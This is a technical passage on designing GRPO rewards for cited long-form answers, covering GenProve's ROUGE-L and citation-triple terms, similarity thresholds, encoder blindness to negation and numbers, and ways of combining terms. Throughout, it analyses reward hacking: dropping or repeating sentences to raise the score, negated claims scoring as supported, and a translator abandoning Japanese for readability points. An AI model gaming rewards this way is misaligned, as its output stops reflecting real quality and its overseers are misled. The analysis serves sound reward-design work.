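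Here a · b is the sum of the products of matching entries, and the length of a list is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. For the short lists (3, 4) and (4, 3), the sum of products is 12 + 12 = 24 and both lengths are 5, so the similarity is 24/25 = 0.96. A value of 1 means the lists point in the same direction, and a value near 0 usually means the sentences are largely unrelated.

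An answer sentence scores 0 if its similarity to the closest reference sentence is below 0.45. The effect of this matching threshold depends on the encoder.

Sentences that pass go on to the second step, which uses ROUGE-L to measure shared wording. Lin proposed this measure in *ROUGE* (2004) for scoring summaries. It finds the longest series of words that appears in both sentences in the same order, though not necessarily side by side. Recall is the length of this series divided by the number of words in the reference sentence, and precision is the same length divided by the number of words in the answer sentence. ROUGE-L combines the two, most simply as an F1 score, which weights them equally.

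Lin's example uses "police killed the gunman" as the reference. The sentence "police kill the gunman" shares three of the four words in order and scores 0.75, while "the gunman kill police" shares only "the gunman" in order and scores 0.5, which is high for a sentence that reverses who killed whom.

The content term is the average over the sentences the model wrote:

content term = (sum of sentence scores) / (number of sentences in the model's answer)

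ROUGE-L measures wording, which is a weak guide to truth. Suppose the reference answer is "Builders completed the tower in March 1889." The same sentence with the year changed to 1989 shares six of seven words and scores 0.86. The accurate paraphrase "Work on it ended in March 1889" shares only "in March 1889" and scores 0.43. Training on ROUGE-L therefore teaches the model to write like the reference answers, which helps only to the extent that those answers are good.

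### The citation term

The citation term runs in the opposite direction. For each reference sentence, the program finds the closest sentence in the model's answer. If their similarity is below 0.50, the reference sentence scores 0. Otherwise the program compares the two sets of triples:

- Precision is the share of the model's triples that also appear in the reference.
- Recall is the share of the reference's triples that the model reproduced.

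The score is the F1 of the two. If the reference lists two triples and the model gives one of them and nothing else, precision is 1, recall is 0.5 and F1 is 0.67. The term is the average over the reference sentences:

citation term = (sum of F1 scores) / (number of sentences in the reference answer)

A triple counts only if its document, sentence and relation all match the reference answer. A response gets no credit for citing the right sentence with the wrong relation, or for citing a different sentence that states the same fact.

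This term doesn't check whether the source supports what the model wrote. An answer that changed the tower's completion date to March 1989 would almost certainly still match the reference sentence. If it cited the right passage with the right relation, it would get full marks for its citation, on top of 0.86 for its content. The reward penalises citations only when the triples differ from the reference, although Wei and colleagues describe it as penalising citations that don't support the claim.

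The total reward is a weighted sum:

reward = α × content term + β × citation term

The paper doesn't give values for α or β. Only their ratio matters, because scaling every reward by the same factor leaves GRPO's advantages unchanged. The training settings list a β of 0.02, but this is probably the strength of the penalty for drifting from the original model, which is also usually written as β.

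### How leaving a sentence out can raise the reward

Suppose the model's answer and the reference each have three sentences, and each sentence in the answer is closest to its counterpart in the reference. This example uses the published thresholds and illustrative weights of 0.5 each.

| Sentence | Cosine similarity | ROUGE-L | Triple F1 | Adds to content | Adds to citations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
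| First | 0.92 | 0.80 | 0.67 | 0.80 | 0.67 |
| Second | 0.55 | 0.35 | 0.67 | 0.35 | 0.67 |
| Third | 0.40 | 0.20 | 1.00 | 0 | 0 |
| Average | | | | 0.383 | 0.444 |

The reward is 0.5 × 0.383 + 0.5 × 0.444 = 0.414. The third sentence has perfect citations, but its similarity of 0.40 is below both thresholds, so it adds nothing to either term.

The answer's third sentence still counts when the program averages the content scores, so deleting it raises the average by dividing the same 1.15 points by two instead of three. The citation term stays the same, because it is averaged over the reference sentences and the third of those already scored 0. Replacing the answer's third sentence with a copy of its first raises the score even more, because the copy earns another 0.80 for content.

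| Answer | Content term | Citation term | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three sentences | 0.383 | 0.444 | 0.414 |
| Third sentence deleted | 0.575 | 0.444 | 0.510 |
| Third sentence replaced by a copy of the first | 0.650 | 0.444 | 0.547 |

If these three answers made up a GRPO group, their advantages would be −1.36, 0.35 and 1.01. Training would make the complete answer less likely and the repetitive one more likely. Adding more copies of the first sentence would push the reward towards 0.622.

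More generally, deleting a sentence raises the content term whenever the sentence scores below the average of the others. The citation term counteracts this only if the deleted sentence was earning citation points. Deleting the second sentence as well would raise the content term to 0.800 but forfeit the 0.67 that sentence earned for citations. If the first sentence earned no citation points to replace them, the reward would be 0.511, almost the same as before. With the content term alone, the first sentence by itself would score highest of these answers.

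This follows from arithmetic, and Wei and colleagues don't report that GenProve drops or repeats sentences. Several things would discourage it from doing so: the model is first fine-tuned on complete answers, the penalty for drifting keeps it near them, and training lasted only about 450 steps. They argue that repeating a few supported claims can't explain their gains in citation F1, because that score is averaged over the reference sentences. This is correct for citations, but the content term has no such protection.

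Averaging the content scores over the reference sentences would remove the incentive to omit or repeat content. But padding would then go unpenalized, because extra sentences would no longer lower the average. A designer would need to score content over both the answer's sentences and the reference's, as the F1 of the triples already does for citations.

### Removing one term at a time

Wei and colleagues trained several versions of the model, each without one part of the method. The table also includes the original Qwen3-8B, which received only instructions and one example.

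| Version | ROUGE-L | BLEU | METEOR | Triple precision | Triple recall | Triple F1 | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, no training | 51.80 | 35.56 | 55.38 | 37.78 | 30.56 | 32.53 | 2.25 |
| No reinforcement learning | 56.08 | 41.82 | 59.96 | 53.22 | 51.65 | 50.48 | 2.62 |
| Full GenProve | 57.25 | 42.22 | 59.39 | 54.96 | 51.26 | 51.21 | 3.14 |
| No citation term | 36.85 | 11.94 | 25.06 | 27.10 | 24.08 | 24.67 | 2.20 |
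| No content term | 38.72 | 24.60 | 54.97 | 67.27 | 58.60 | 60.32 | 2.71 |

BLEU measures how many of the answer's short word sequences appear in the reference, and penalises answers shorter than the reference. METEOR also compares words but gives more weight to how much of the reference the answer covers. The judge is a language model that gives scores from 0 to 5.

Supervised fine-tuning raised triple F1 by 18 points, and reinforcement learning added another 0.7. Reinforcement learning also raised BLEU by 0.4, while METEOR and triple recall fell slightly. With 658 test answers and one reported run of each version, differences this small could be chance. One likely reason for the small gains is that fine-tuning already teaches the model to reproduce reference answers, and the reward mostly trains the same behavior.

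The same point applies to the comparison with other models. GenProve beat all 14 that Wei and colleagues tested, including the 355-billion-parameter GLM-4.5, which had a triple F1 of 44.55. But those models were given only one example of the labelling, and the test counts exact agreement with ReFInE's labels.

### The gain from the judge

Reinforcement learning raises the judge's score more, from 2.62 to 3.14. This score is the average of five scores, one for the text, one for the citations overall and one for each relation. If the reference uses a relation that the answer never uses, the answer scores 0 for that relation. A model can therefore raise its average by labelling more sentences as compression or inference, even if exact agreement with the reference barely changes. Wei and colleagues report the five scores for the full model but not for the version without reinforcement learning,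 so it is unclear which improved.

They defend the judge by comparing it with three expert raters, who scored 200 answers from each model. Across the 15 models, the judge's average scores correlated with the raters' at 0.94. A correlation that high is easier to reach when the models range from nearly useless to good, and it is weaker evidence of how well the judge compares models of similar quality. The raters gave GPT-5 an average of 2.72, the second-highest, while the judge gave it 2.23 and ranked it seventh. This 0.49 gap is nearly as large as the gain from reinforcement learning.

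The judge's and the human raters' scores also differ on whether training improved the text itself. The judge scored GenProve's text at 3.98, slightly below the untrained Qwen3-8B's 4.02. The human raters scored GenProve's text higher, at 4.29 to 4.03.

### Why each term needs the other

Without the content term, triple F1 was nine points higher than in the full model and BLEU was almost 18 points lower. Including the term therefore brought the text closer to the reference but made the citations somewhat less accurate. A different ratio of α to β would presumably change this tradeoff.

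In this version, METEOR fell by 7% and BLEU by 42%. That would be consistent with answers that covered the reference but added other text around it. The citation term would allow this because it ignores any answer sentence that isn't the closest match for a reference sentence. It also ignores differences in wording once the similarity reaches 0.50.

Without the citation term, training on content alone made the content worse. ROUGE-L fell from 56.08 after fine-tuning to 36.85, and BLEU fell from 41.82 to 11.94. Wei and colleagues observe that similarity alone can't enforce precise citations, which explains the fall in F1 but not the lower ROUGE-L and BLEU scores.

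One possible explanation is that the model leaves sentences out. With the content term alone, the reward is highest when the model writes only the sentences it can match closely. The first sentence of a reference answer is often easy to match because it restates the question, and each sentence after it could lower the average score.

Three features of the results fit this hypothesis:

- Triple precision, recall and F1 all fell to about half of their values after fine-tuning. All three are averages over the reference sentences, so an answer that left out half of those sentences would have this effect.
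- METEOR, which depends heavily on covering the reference, fell by 58% compared with the full model.
- BLEU fell furthest, by 72%. Its length penalty alone takes away 63% of the score of an answer half as long as the reference.

By contrast, correctness on ambiguous factual questions held up when Huang and colleagues removed the citation parts of their reward. Their reward subtracts points for missing facts.

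The hypothesis is unproven. The run may have become unstable, or the model may have repeated sentences as well as dropping them. Wei and colleagues report neither answer lengths nor sample answers for this version, and either would help settle the question.

### Weak results on inference

GenProve's overall F1 hides large differences between the relations. The human ratings in the table run from 0 to 5.

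| Relation | Share of test triples | Qwen3-8B F1 | GenProve F1 | Human rating of GenProve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quotation | 63% | 48.68 | 65.31 | 4.16 |
| Compression | 15% | 7.70 | 25.82 | 2.57 |
| Inference | 22% | 11.34 | 29.36 | 1.94 |

Training more than doubled the scores for compression and inference, and no other model scored higher on either. Both scores are still low, and Wei and colleagues conclude that models can point to copied text far more reliably than they can trace their own reasoning.

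Part of the difficulty may come from the relation labels. When Wei and colleagues counted only whether GenProve cited the right documents, its F1 was 92.43, so most of the errors must come from choosing the wrong sentence within a document or the wrong relation. The paper doesn't report a score for sentences alone, which would separate the two. People often disagree about relations, so some of the apparent failures at inference are probably disagreements about which label applies.

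They describe four types of error, with an example of each but no counts:

- Wrong sentence. Asked what koalas eat, a model cited a sentence saying that koalas live in eucalyptus forests. A sentence in another document said that they feed almost entirely on eucalyptus leaves.
- Missing citations. Some factual sentences have no triples. In the printed example, about the first non-European to win football's Ballon d'Or, the model actually left out the reference's second sentence along with its citation.
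- Detached citations. The triples arrive late or separately from the sentence they belong to. In one case the answer named the right roller coaster, and no triples followed.
- Wrong relation. The model cites the right source sentences but labels them incorrectly.

The example of a wrong relation concerns the price Elon Musk paid for Twitter. The model and the reference cited the same two source sentences, but one labelled both as inference and the other labelled both as compression, so the citation term would score this answer 0. The version labelled as inference, "The final price of the deal was $44 billion", copies one of the cited sentences word for word and should count as a quotation under ReFInE's own definition. A designer who wants to keep the relation labels could give partial credit for citing the right sentence even when the label is disputed.

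## Setting the thresholds for matching and support

GenProve credits a sentence only if its similarity to the reference reaches a threshold of 0.45 for content or 0.50 for citations. Wei and colleagues don't publish a sweep of other values. The three-sentence example from the previous section shows how the choice of threshold affects the reward. Its sentences have similarities of 0.92, 0.55 and 0.40 to their reference sentences, and the two terms are weighted 0.5 each.

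| Thresholds | Content term | Citation term | Reward, all three sentences | Reward, first sentence only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both 0.30 | 0.450 | 0.778 | 0.614 | 0.511 |
| 0.45 and 0.50 (published) | 0.383 | 0.444 | 0.414 | 0.511 |
| Both 0.60 | 0.267 | 0.222 | 0.244 | 0.511 |

### Loose and strict matching

With both thresholds at 0.30, the third sentence passes. Its wording adds 0.033 to the reward, and its citations, which now get full marks, add 0.167. Suppose the reference sentence names the tower's builder, and the model wrote that the tower attracts crowds of visitors but cited the triple for the builder. The two sentences are loosely similar because both are about the tower, so the model gets full credit for citing a source that doesn't support what it wrote.

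With both thresholds at 0.60, the second sentence fails. If it is a correct paraphrase with mostly correct citations, the model loses credit for a good sentence. Conclusions lose credit in the same way. If the reference says construction began in January 1887 and ended in March 1889, "Construction took just over two years" is accurate but shares almost no wording with it. A strict threshold therefore favours sentences worded like the reference and discourages inference, which GenProve already handles worst.

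Strict thresholds also strengthen the incentive to write less. An answer with only the first sentence earns 0.511 in every row of the table, assuming it earns no citation points for the other two reference sentences. At a threshold of 0.60, that is more than double the reward for the complete answer, and the complete answer earns more only at 0.30. Loosening the threshold can therefore remove this incentive but introduce a different bad one.

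The clearest published sweep of thresholds in GRPO training is on a video task rather than a text one. *OPERA* (2026) trains a model to locate an object in a video from a description. It divides the area shared by the predicted and correct boxes by their combined area, and the reward depends on whether the result reaches a threshold.

| Overlap threshold | Training reward | Final segmentation score |
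|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | Settled near 0.75 | 26.7 |
| 0.5 | Rose from 0.48 to 0.80 | 53.3 |
| 0.7 | Stayed near 0.20 for the first 1,500 steps | 21.0 |

With an overlap threshold of 0.3, the model learned to draw boxes that were too large. Its training reward was almost as high as in the best run, so the reward curve alone would not have revealed the problem. At 0.7, the early boxes rarely passed, so the model had little to learn from. The threshold mattered more than any other setting in the model's GRPO training. The best overlap threshold can't be used to choose one for text, because an overlap of 0.5 and a cosine similarity of 0.5 measure unrelated things, but both failures could also occur with sentences.

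### When a term stops teaching

GRPO learns nothing from a group whose answers all earn the same reward. For a reward that is either 0 or 1, *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) gives the share of groups in which this happens:

share of silent groups = p^G + (1 − p)^G

Here p is the chance that an answer passes and G is the number of answers per group. With eight answers, the share grows quickly as passing becomes rare:

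| Chance that an answer passes | Silent groups |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.8% |
| 30% | 5.8% |
| 10% | 43% |
| 5% | 66% |
| 2% | 85% |

Such rates occur in practice. *SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR* (2026) reports that 85% of groups taught the model nothing at the worst point of training. The same rates arise when nearly every answer passes, so a very loose pass-or-fail test also stops teaching the model. GenProve's terms are less affected by a loose threshold, because answers above it still differ in their ROUGE-L or triple scores.

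One term in a composite reward can stop contributing to training without anyone noticing. Suppose every answer in a group scores 0 for citations but the content scores differ. The total reward still varies, and GRPO rescales that variation to its usual size, so training continues at full strength on content alone. A designer can detect this by logging each term separately. *SCOPE-RL* (2026) defines a suitable measure, the share of prompts for which the reward varies within the group, which can be computed for each term.

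When answers are close to the threshold, training can also strongly favour one phrasing over another that is just as good. Suppose four answers differ only slightly in the wording of their third sentence. All four have perfect citations, but the similarity is 0.51 in one answer and 0.49 in the others. Crossing the citation threshold of 0.50 raises the first answer's reward by 0.167. If the content scores are equal, the first answer's advantage is 1.73 and each of the others has an advantage of −0.58.

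A designer could let the credit rise gradually instead of jumping at a single threshold, for example from zero at a similarity of 0.40 to full credit at 0.60. Small changes in wording would then affect the credit less, but the credit would still depend on what the similarity score can detect.

### Negations and numbers

The reference sentence "Builders completed the tower in March 1889" and its negation, "Builders never completed the tower in March 1889", have a ROUGE-L of 0.93. An answer consisting only of the negated sentence earns 0.97 if the model keeps the correct triples and the sentence passes the thresholds. The accurate paraphrase "Work on it ended in March 1889" has a ROUGE-L of 0.43 and earns at most 0.71. Raising the thresholds would help only if the encoder placed the negated sentence further from the reference than it placed the paraphrase, and the published measurements suggest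 that it often would not.

In *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations*, Truong, Verspoor and colleagues (2025) compared sentences with "Global warming is real" using both the popular encoder MPNet and a version of it they had trained further on negated and hedged sentences.

| Sentence | MPNet | After further training |
|---|---|---|
| A flat denial that calls it a hoax | 0.81 | 0.39 |
| A doubtful version that calls the evidence insufficient | 0.72 | 0.58 |
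| An emphatic restatement that calls it beyond doubt | 0.78 | 0.85 |

With the original encoder, any threshold that accepts the restatement also accepts the denial. The further training fixed this example and raised the score on a retrieval test built around negation from 8.1% to 40.6%, where chance is 25%. But the score fell from 43.1 to 35.8 on ordinary retrieval and from 80.3 to 77.5 on a general test of sentence similarity.

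Other encoders have the same problem as MPNet. *Enhancing Negation Awareness in Universal Text Embeddings* (Cao, 2025) compares the sentence "Polar bear DNA may help fight obesity" with a close paraphrase and with its own negation. Eight of nine encoders rated the negation as more similar than the paraphrase, and the ninth scored the two equally. The negation scored between 0.93 and 0.97. Across a standard collection of sentence pairs, negated pairs scored at least 0.6 with every encoder, so nearly all of these pairs would pass GenProve's thresholds.

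Cao's results also show that a threshold chosen for one encoder may be useless for another. For pairs that people had rated as dissimilar, most encoders gave similarities between 0.2 and 0.8, but the E5 family gave 0.6 to 1. With an E5 encoder, a threshold of 0.45 or 0.50 would accept almost every pair. GenProve describes the encoder in its reward only as a Sentence-Transformer, a name that covers a large family of models.

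Length may make the problem worse, because one word is a smaller part of a long sentence. In a single example from *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026), two sentences about research grants had a similarity of 0.96. Each was more than 40 words long, and they differed only by the words "very well". Negating one of them raised the similarity to 0.98.

Encoders do little better with numbers. In *Revealing the Numeracy Gap*, Deng, Duan and colleagues (2025) tested 13 encoders on 1,000 financial questions, each with two answers that differed only in a number. For example, an encoder should place "Who owns over 15% of the company?" closer to "Investor Alice owns a 20% stake" than to "Investor Alice owns a 5% stake". Across 18 ways of writing the numbers, the encoders chose correctly 54% of the time on average, where chance is 50%. With four-digit whole numbers, they were right exactly half the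 time.

This test is harder than matching two statements because the encoder has to represent that 20 is more than 15. Deng and colleagues also excluded dates, so the test doesn't measure how far apart an encoder places 1889 and 1989. A sentence with the wrong year should be slightly less similar to the reference than an exact copy, but the rest of the sentence is identical, so the similarity will probably stay far above any threshold loose enough to accept a paraphrase.

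A program could compare the numbers, dates and negating words in each matched pair directly. This would catch the simplest errors but miss "hoax", and it would reject "just over two years" as a summary of two dates.

### Similarity as a cheap content reward

Embedding similarity takes little compute. Akarajaradwong, Chaksangchaichot and colleagues (2025) measured how much compute it saves in *Aligning LLMs for Thai Legal Question Answering with Efficient Semantic-Similarity Rewards*. They trained three 7-billion-parameter models with GRPO to answer questions about Thai law from up to ten legal provisions. The models wrote an answer and then listed the provisions the answer relied on.

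The citation part of the reward was the F1 between the listed provisions and the correct ones, plus 1 point for the right format and 0.5 for citing provisions from the prompt. If the model cited a provision that was not in the prompt, the whole reward was zero. For content, they compared two options:

- An encoder, BGE-M3, gave the similarity between the whole answer and the reference answer. This score had no threshold.
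- A 72-billion-parameter judge, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, scored how much of the reference the answer covered (0, 0.5 or 1) and whether it avoided contradicting the reference (0 or 1).

Training took 104 GPU-hours (about $85) with the encoder and up to 264 GPU-hours (about $216) with the judge. The table shows the results as percentages. Consistency is the share of answers that don't contradict the reference. GPT-4o, which was not used in training, judged coverage and consistency.

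| Model and content reward | Finance law: citation F1 | Coverage | Consistency | Tax rulings: citation F1 | Coverage | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, untrained | 41.0 | 59.1 | 84.0 | 21.1 | 33.3 | 57.3 |
| Qwen2.5, judge | 68.0 | 63.2 | 86.0 | 16.8 | 29.3 | 56.3 |
| Qwen2.5, similarity | 71.5 | 72.0 | 82.3 | 15.6 | 31.7 | 56.7 |
| Typhoon2, untrained | 36.0 | 55.9 | 85.5 | 12.7 | 33.3 | 54.7 |
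| Typhoon2, judge | 65.1 | 70.9 | 90.3 | 20.4 | 38.0 | 58.3 |
| Typhoon2, similarity | 68.3 | 77.4 | 87.6 | 21.1 | 36.3 | 49.3 |
| OpenThaiGPT1.5, untrained | 43.0 | 55.6 | 82.3 | 18.5 | 33.7 | 54.0 |
| OpenThaiGPT1.5, judge | 72.0 | 66.8 | 87.1 | 20.9 | 36.7 | 56.0 |
| OpenThaiGPT1.5, similarity | 70.2 | 72.1 | 85.5 | 24.8 | 25.0 | 60.0 |

On the finance questions, which resemble the training data, the encoder-based reward led to higher citation F1 than the judge for two of the three models and higher coverage for all three, by seven points on average. But consistency was lower for all three, by 2.6 points on average, and for Qwen2.5 it fell below the untrained model's. An encoder insensitive to negation would produce this pattern, because the reward would favour answers that contain the right material and barely penalise them for contradicting it. Longer answers could also explain it, since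 they cover more and have more room for mistakes.

The tax rulings were harder. Their reference answers averaged about 606 characters, against 75 for the finance questions, and relied on an average of 2.62 provisions instead of one. The search step also failed to find many of these, which capped citation F1 at 48.1. The results on the tax rulings are mixed and noisy, with standard deviations of up to 8.5 points across three rounds of answering for the models in the table. Akarajaradwong and colleagues also compared the encoder's scores with the training judge's, and found that answers with better coverage were more similar to the reference on the finance questions but not on the tax rulings.

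One tax case shows that the similarity score can miss errors in legal reasoning. To decide whether a state agency owed stamp duty on an agreement to fund research, the model had to class the agreement as a taxable contract for work and then recognise that the agency's commercial activities ruled out its exemption. The model trained with the judge did both, but the one trained on similarity skipped the first step and concluded that the agency was exempt, which differs from the correct conclusion, at least in English, by the word "not".

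Rewarding similarity was still better than giving no content reward. When Akarajaradwong and colleagues trained OpenThaiGPT1.5 with a reward for citations alone, citation F1 on the finance questions was 67.0, three points lower than with the similarity reward, and coverage fell slightly below the untrained model's. They trained each configuration only once, so small differences between rewards may not be reliable.

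### Thresholds on a checker's probability

A support threshold applies to a checker's estimate of the probability that the source supports a sentence. Because the checker takes the source as input, it may catch the wrong year or the added "never". But probabilities from different checkers are no more comparable than similarities from different encoders.

Pham and colleagues used two checkers with very different thresholds. In training, a sentence counted as supported if Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B gave it a probability of at least 0.5. In testing, they asked Gemma-4-31B a yes-or-no question and counted a sentence as an error only if the probability of "Yes" was below 3.5 in ten billion. They chose the test threshold using half of a set of human-labelled answers. On the other half, the Gemma checker had a balanced accuracy of 0.81, against 0.75 for the training checker. Balanced accuracy averages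 the share of supported sentences accepted and the share of unsupported sentences rejected, so guessing scores 0.5.

The threshold is so extreme because Gemma's probabilities were nearly all close to 0 or 1. The probability was below 0.001 for 46% of sentences and above 0.999 for 42%. A threshold of 0.5 would have marked at least 46% of the sentences as errors.

The same threshold is also, in effect, looser for longer sources. Pham and colleagues split long passages into chunks and used the highest probability from any chunk, so an unsupported sentence has more chances to pass when the passage is longer.

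*Diagnosing Multi-step Reasoning Failures in Black-box LLMs via Stepwise Confidence Attribution* (2026) tested entailment thresholds from 0.5 to 0.9 and found stable results between 0.7 and 0.8 and worse results outside that range. A threshold that works in this setting may be too loose for a reward, because the task was to detect errors in finished reasoning and no model was learning to exploit the checker.

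### Binary and graded credit

Once a sentence passes the threshold, the reward can give it full credit or credit that grows with the checker's confidence. Pham and colleagues use this graded formula for probabilities above the threshold, and give no credit below it:

credit = 1 − ln(probability) / ln(threshold)

With a threshold of 0.5, the two kinds of credit compare as follows:

| Checker's probability | Binary credit | Graded credit |
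|---|---|---|
| 0.45 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.51 | 1 | 0.03 |
| 0.70 | 1 | 0.49 |
| 0.90 | 1 | 0.85 |
| 0.99 | 1 | 0.99 |

Graded credit removes the jump in reward at the threshold and rewards the model more for sentences that the checker is more confident about. Pham and colleagues found higher error rates with binary credit than with graded credit on all five test sets. The advantage should shrink with a checker like Gemma, whose probabilities are nearly all close to 0 or 1, because graded credit then becomes almost binary.

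*Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) found the opposite. It trained Qwen3-8B with a binary reward for the whole answer, based on whether another model found any contradiction with retrieved documents. This reduced false claims more than a continuous reward based on VeriScore, a measure of factual accuracy. The paper argues that the continuous reward did worse because it is sensitive to writing style and to noise in the checker's scores. GRPO can amplify this noise because it rescales even small differences between answers' rewards.

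The two results don't directly conflict. Pham and colleagues changed only the credit for each sentence and kept the same checker and threshold. The other comparison also changed what the checker tested for, so it doesn't isolate the effect of binary credit. Together, the results suggest using graded credit only when differences in the checker's confidence reflect differences in support, which a designer can test on labelled sentences.

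### Choosing a threshold from labelled pairs

The same kind of test can set either threshold. For matching, people label pairs of sentences according to whether they state the same thing. For support, they label pairs of a sentence and its source. The procedure is then:

1. Collect pairs from the model's own answers, and add some with changed numbers and inserted negations.
2. Score every pair with the encoder or checker that will supply the reward.
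3. On half the pairs, count the wrongly accepted and wrongly rejected pairs at each possible threshold, and choose the one with the lowest cost.
4. Measure the error rates again on the other half.
5. Sample groups of answers from the model before reinforcement learning, and count how often the term is the same for the whole group.

The best threshold depends on the cost of each kind of error. The counts below are invented, for 100 matching and 100 non-matching pairs.

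| Threshold | Matches wrongly rejected | Non-matches wrongly accepted | Cost if the errors count equally | Cost if wrong acceptance counts three times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 5 | 40 | 45 | 125 |
| 0.50 | 15 | 15 | 30 | 60 |
| 0.60 | 40 | 5 | 45 | 55 |

If wrong acceptance and wrong rejection are equally bad, a threshold of 0.50 is best. If wrong acceptance is three times as bad, 0.60 is slightly better. Wrong acceptance deserves some extra weight in a reward because training can exploit it. If the last step shows that the stricter threshold leaves many groups without a training signal, more supervised fine-tuning may help by raising the share of answers that pass.

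The choice of labelled pairs can matter more than the calculation used to set a threshold. In *The Semantic Illusion*, Sinha (2025) set thresholds for detecting unsupported answers using a score that combined embedding similarity, entailment and word overlap. Higher scores meant an answer was more likely to be unsupported. The method sets the threshold so that about 95% of known unsupported answers score at or above it. With 629 examples, the threshold is the 32nd-lowest score.

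On one dataset, Sinha created the unsupported answers by swapping in answers from other questions. The threshold was 0.474, and the method caught 96% of the bad answers and flagged no good ones. On a second dataset, the bad answers were plausible errors written by ChatGPT. Bad answers scored 0.332 on average and good answers 0.302, the threshold fell to 0.060, and the method flagged every good answer as well. Designers who calibrate only on easy, artificial errors could therefore wrongly believe that their threshold works.

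No threshold would have made the embedding score usable on the second dataset. Even when Sinha lowered the target to catching 67% of the bad answers, embeddings flagged about 78% of the good ones. GPT-4o-mini, prompted as a judge, caught the same 67% while flagging 7% of the good answers. Moving the threshold only trades missed bad answers for wrongly flagged good ones, so on data like this a designer has to change the checker.

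## Combining the terms into one reward

Once each term has a formula and thresholds, the designer has to combine the scores into one number. Published systems add the terms, cancel the reward when a condition fails, multiply one term by another, or reward each sentence separately, and many mix these methods. The choice determines which terms a model can score poorly on and still earn a high reward.

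### What each form lets a model trade away

A weighted sum multiplies each term by a fixed weight and adds the results. *Dr.Credit* (2026), which trains agents to write research reports, uses this one:

reward = 0.70 × rubric + 0.15 × citations + 0.05 × format + 0.05 × number of searches + 0.05 × length

The weights determine how much of one score the model can trade for another. Raising the citation score from 0 to its maximum adds 0.15 to the reward, as much as raising the rubric score by 0.21, so the model gains if better citations lower its rubric score by less than that. It can also gain up to 0.10 by searching more and writing more. *RSAT* (2026), on questions about tables, likewise adds citation terms to a score for the answer. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical account of training a search agent, describes the drawback of a similar five-term sum: the agent earned points for grounding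 whether or not its answer was correct, and those points were often easier to get.

A gate makes one property non-negotiable. If the answer fails a condition, the reward is zero or negative, however good the rest is. *Think Through Uncertainty* (2026), which trains models to write factual long answers, gives −1 to any answer that breaks the required format or misses set thresholds for relevance, verifiability and faithfulness. All other answers earn:

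reward = (number of true claims) − ε × (number of claims)

Here ε is a fixed penalty per claim, so adding a claim raises the expected reward only if its chance of being true exceeds ε. If ε is too high, the model can score better by breaking the format than by answering. With ε = 0.3, for example, an answer with ten claims, one of them true, would earn 1 − 3 = −2, which is worse than the −1 for breaking the format. A gate also doesn't reward further improvement once an answer passes it, and if nearly every answer fails the gate, most groups give the model nothing to learn from.

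Multiplying the correctness and citation terms rewards citations only when the answer is right. *StructReward* (2026) applies the same idea to reasoning about images. It gives 0.10 for the right format, 0.25 for a correct final answer and, only if that answer is correct, up to 0.86 more for good intermediate steps. The model can no longer raise its reward by giving up correctness for the other term. But wrong answers get the same reward whether their citations are good or bad, so training can't improve citations on questions the model always gets wrong. Multiplying also requires a clear test of whether an answer is right, which rarely exists for a long report.

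*Right in the Right Way* (2026) directly compared adding and multiplying two reward terms: an automatic check of the answer and a second model's score for how closely the answer resembled human examples. Adding and multiplying performed about equally on bug fixing. On a coding task called countdown, the model could easily learn to cheat the automatic check, and the second model could easily detect the cheating. Multiplying did much better there, because a cheating answer received no reward from the product but still received some from the sum.

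Rewarding each sentence separately prevents a different trade, in which an answer's good sentences make up for its bad ones. Pham and colleagues took 38,106 copied sentences in answers from models they had not yet trained, and calculated how GRPO's whole-answer advantage would change the likelihood of each. It would leave half unchanged, because their answers scored exactly the group mean, and would make 72% of the rest more likely. When each sentence gets its own credit, a copied sentence always gets the lowest advantage in its group.

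*Each Reward to Its Relevant Tokens* (2026) divides the reward more finely, by word or part of a word. It computes a separate advantage for each reward and applies it mainly to the parts of the answer that reward depends on. In tests on writing database queries, this scored 1.3 and 1.6 points higher on two averages than spreading the same advantages evenly. For cited answers, the equivalent would be to apply the citation advantage mostly to the citations. But rewards for individual sentences can't penalize the model for leaving a sentence out, so these methods still need a whole-answer term for missing content.

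### Why equal weights rarely mean equal influence

Because GRPO compares each answer only with the others in its group, a term's influence depends on how much its scores vary there as well as on its weight:

effective weight = weight × standard deviation within the group

Suppose the content term has a standard deviation of 0.05 and the citation term has one of 0.20. With equal weights, the citation term has four times as much influence on the combined reward. The table shows a group of four answers with these standard deviations and weights of 0.5 each.

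| Answer | Content | Citations | Reward | Advantage | Advantage with each term standardised first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.65 | 0.40 | 0.525 | −0.73 | 0 |
| B | 0.55 | 0.80 | 0.675 | 0.73 | 0 |
| C | 0.65 | 0.80 | 0.725 | 1.21 | 1 |
| D | 0.55 | 0.40 | 0.475 | −1.21 | −1 |

Response A is one standard deviation above the mean on content and one below on citations, and response B is the reverse. Training on the plain sum makes B more likely and A less likely. That is the right result if 0.1 on the content scale matters as much as 0.1 on the citation scale, but designers rarely have reason to assume this when one score comes from ROUGE-L and the other from a checker.

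*MO-GRPO* (Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues, 2025) derives how strongly each reward term correlates with the advantage in a very large group. If the terms are independent, each term's correlation is its standard deviation divided by the standard deviation of the total. Here, that is 0.24 for content and 0.97 for citations.

The imbalance is worse if the terms conflict. Suppose better-cited answers tend to have worse content, with a correlation of −0.5 between the two scores. The same formula then gives a correlation of −0.28 between content and the advantage, so training on average makes answers with better content less likely, even though content has half of the weight.

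Ichihara and colleagues saw an extreme case of a model improving on one reward term at the expense of another. They trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct to translate English into easily readable Japanese, with one reward for accuracy and another for readability. The readability formula penalised difficult Japanese words, and the model eventually stopped using Japanese characters. In one example, it returned a simplified English sentence that scored 0.99 for readability. GPT-4o-mini preferred the trained model's translations to the original model's only 35.6% of the time. When the team standardised each reward before adding them, the figure rose to 68.8%.

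### Standardising each term first

The program standardises a term by applying GRPO's advantage formula to that term alone. It then multiplies the terms by their weights and adds them. A and B tie in the last column of the table above.

*To Answer or to Abstain* does this for search agents that cite their sources:

advantage = 2 × outcome + 3 × citation coverage − 1 × citation redundancy

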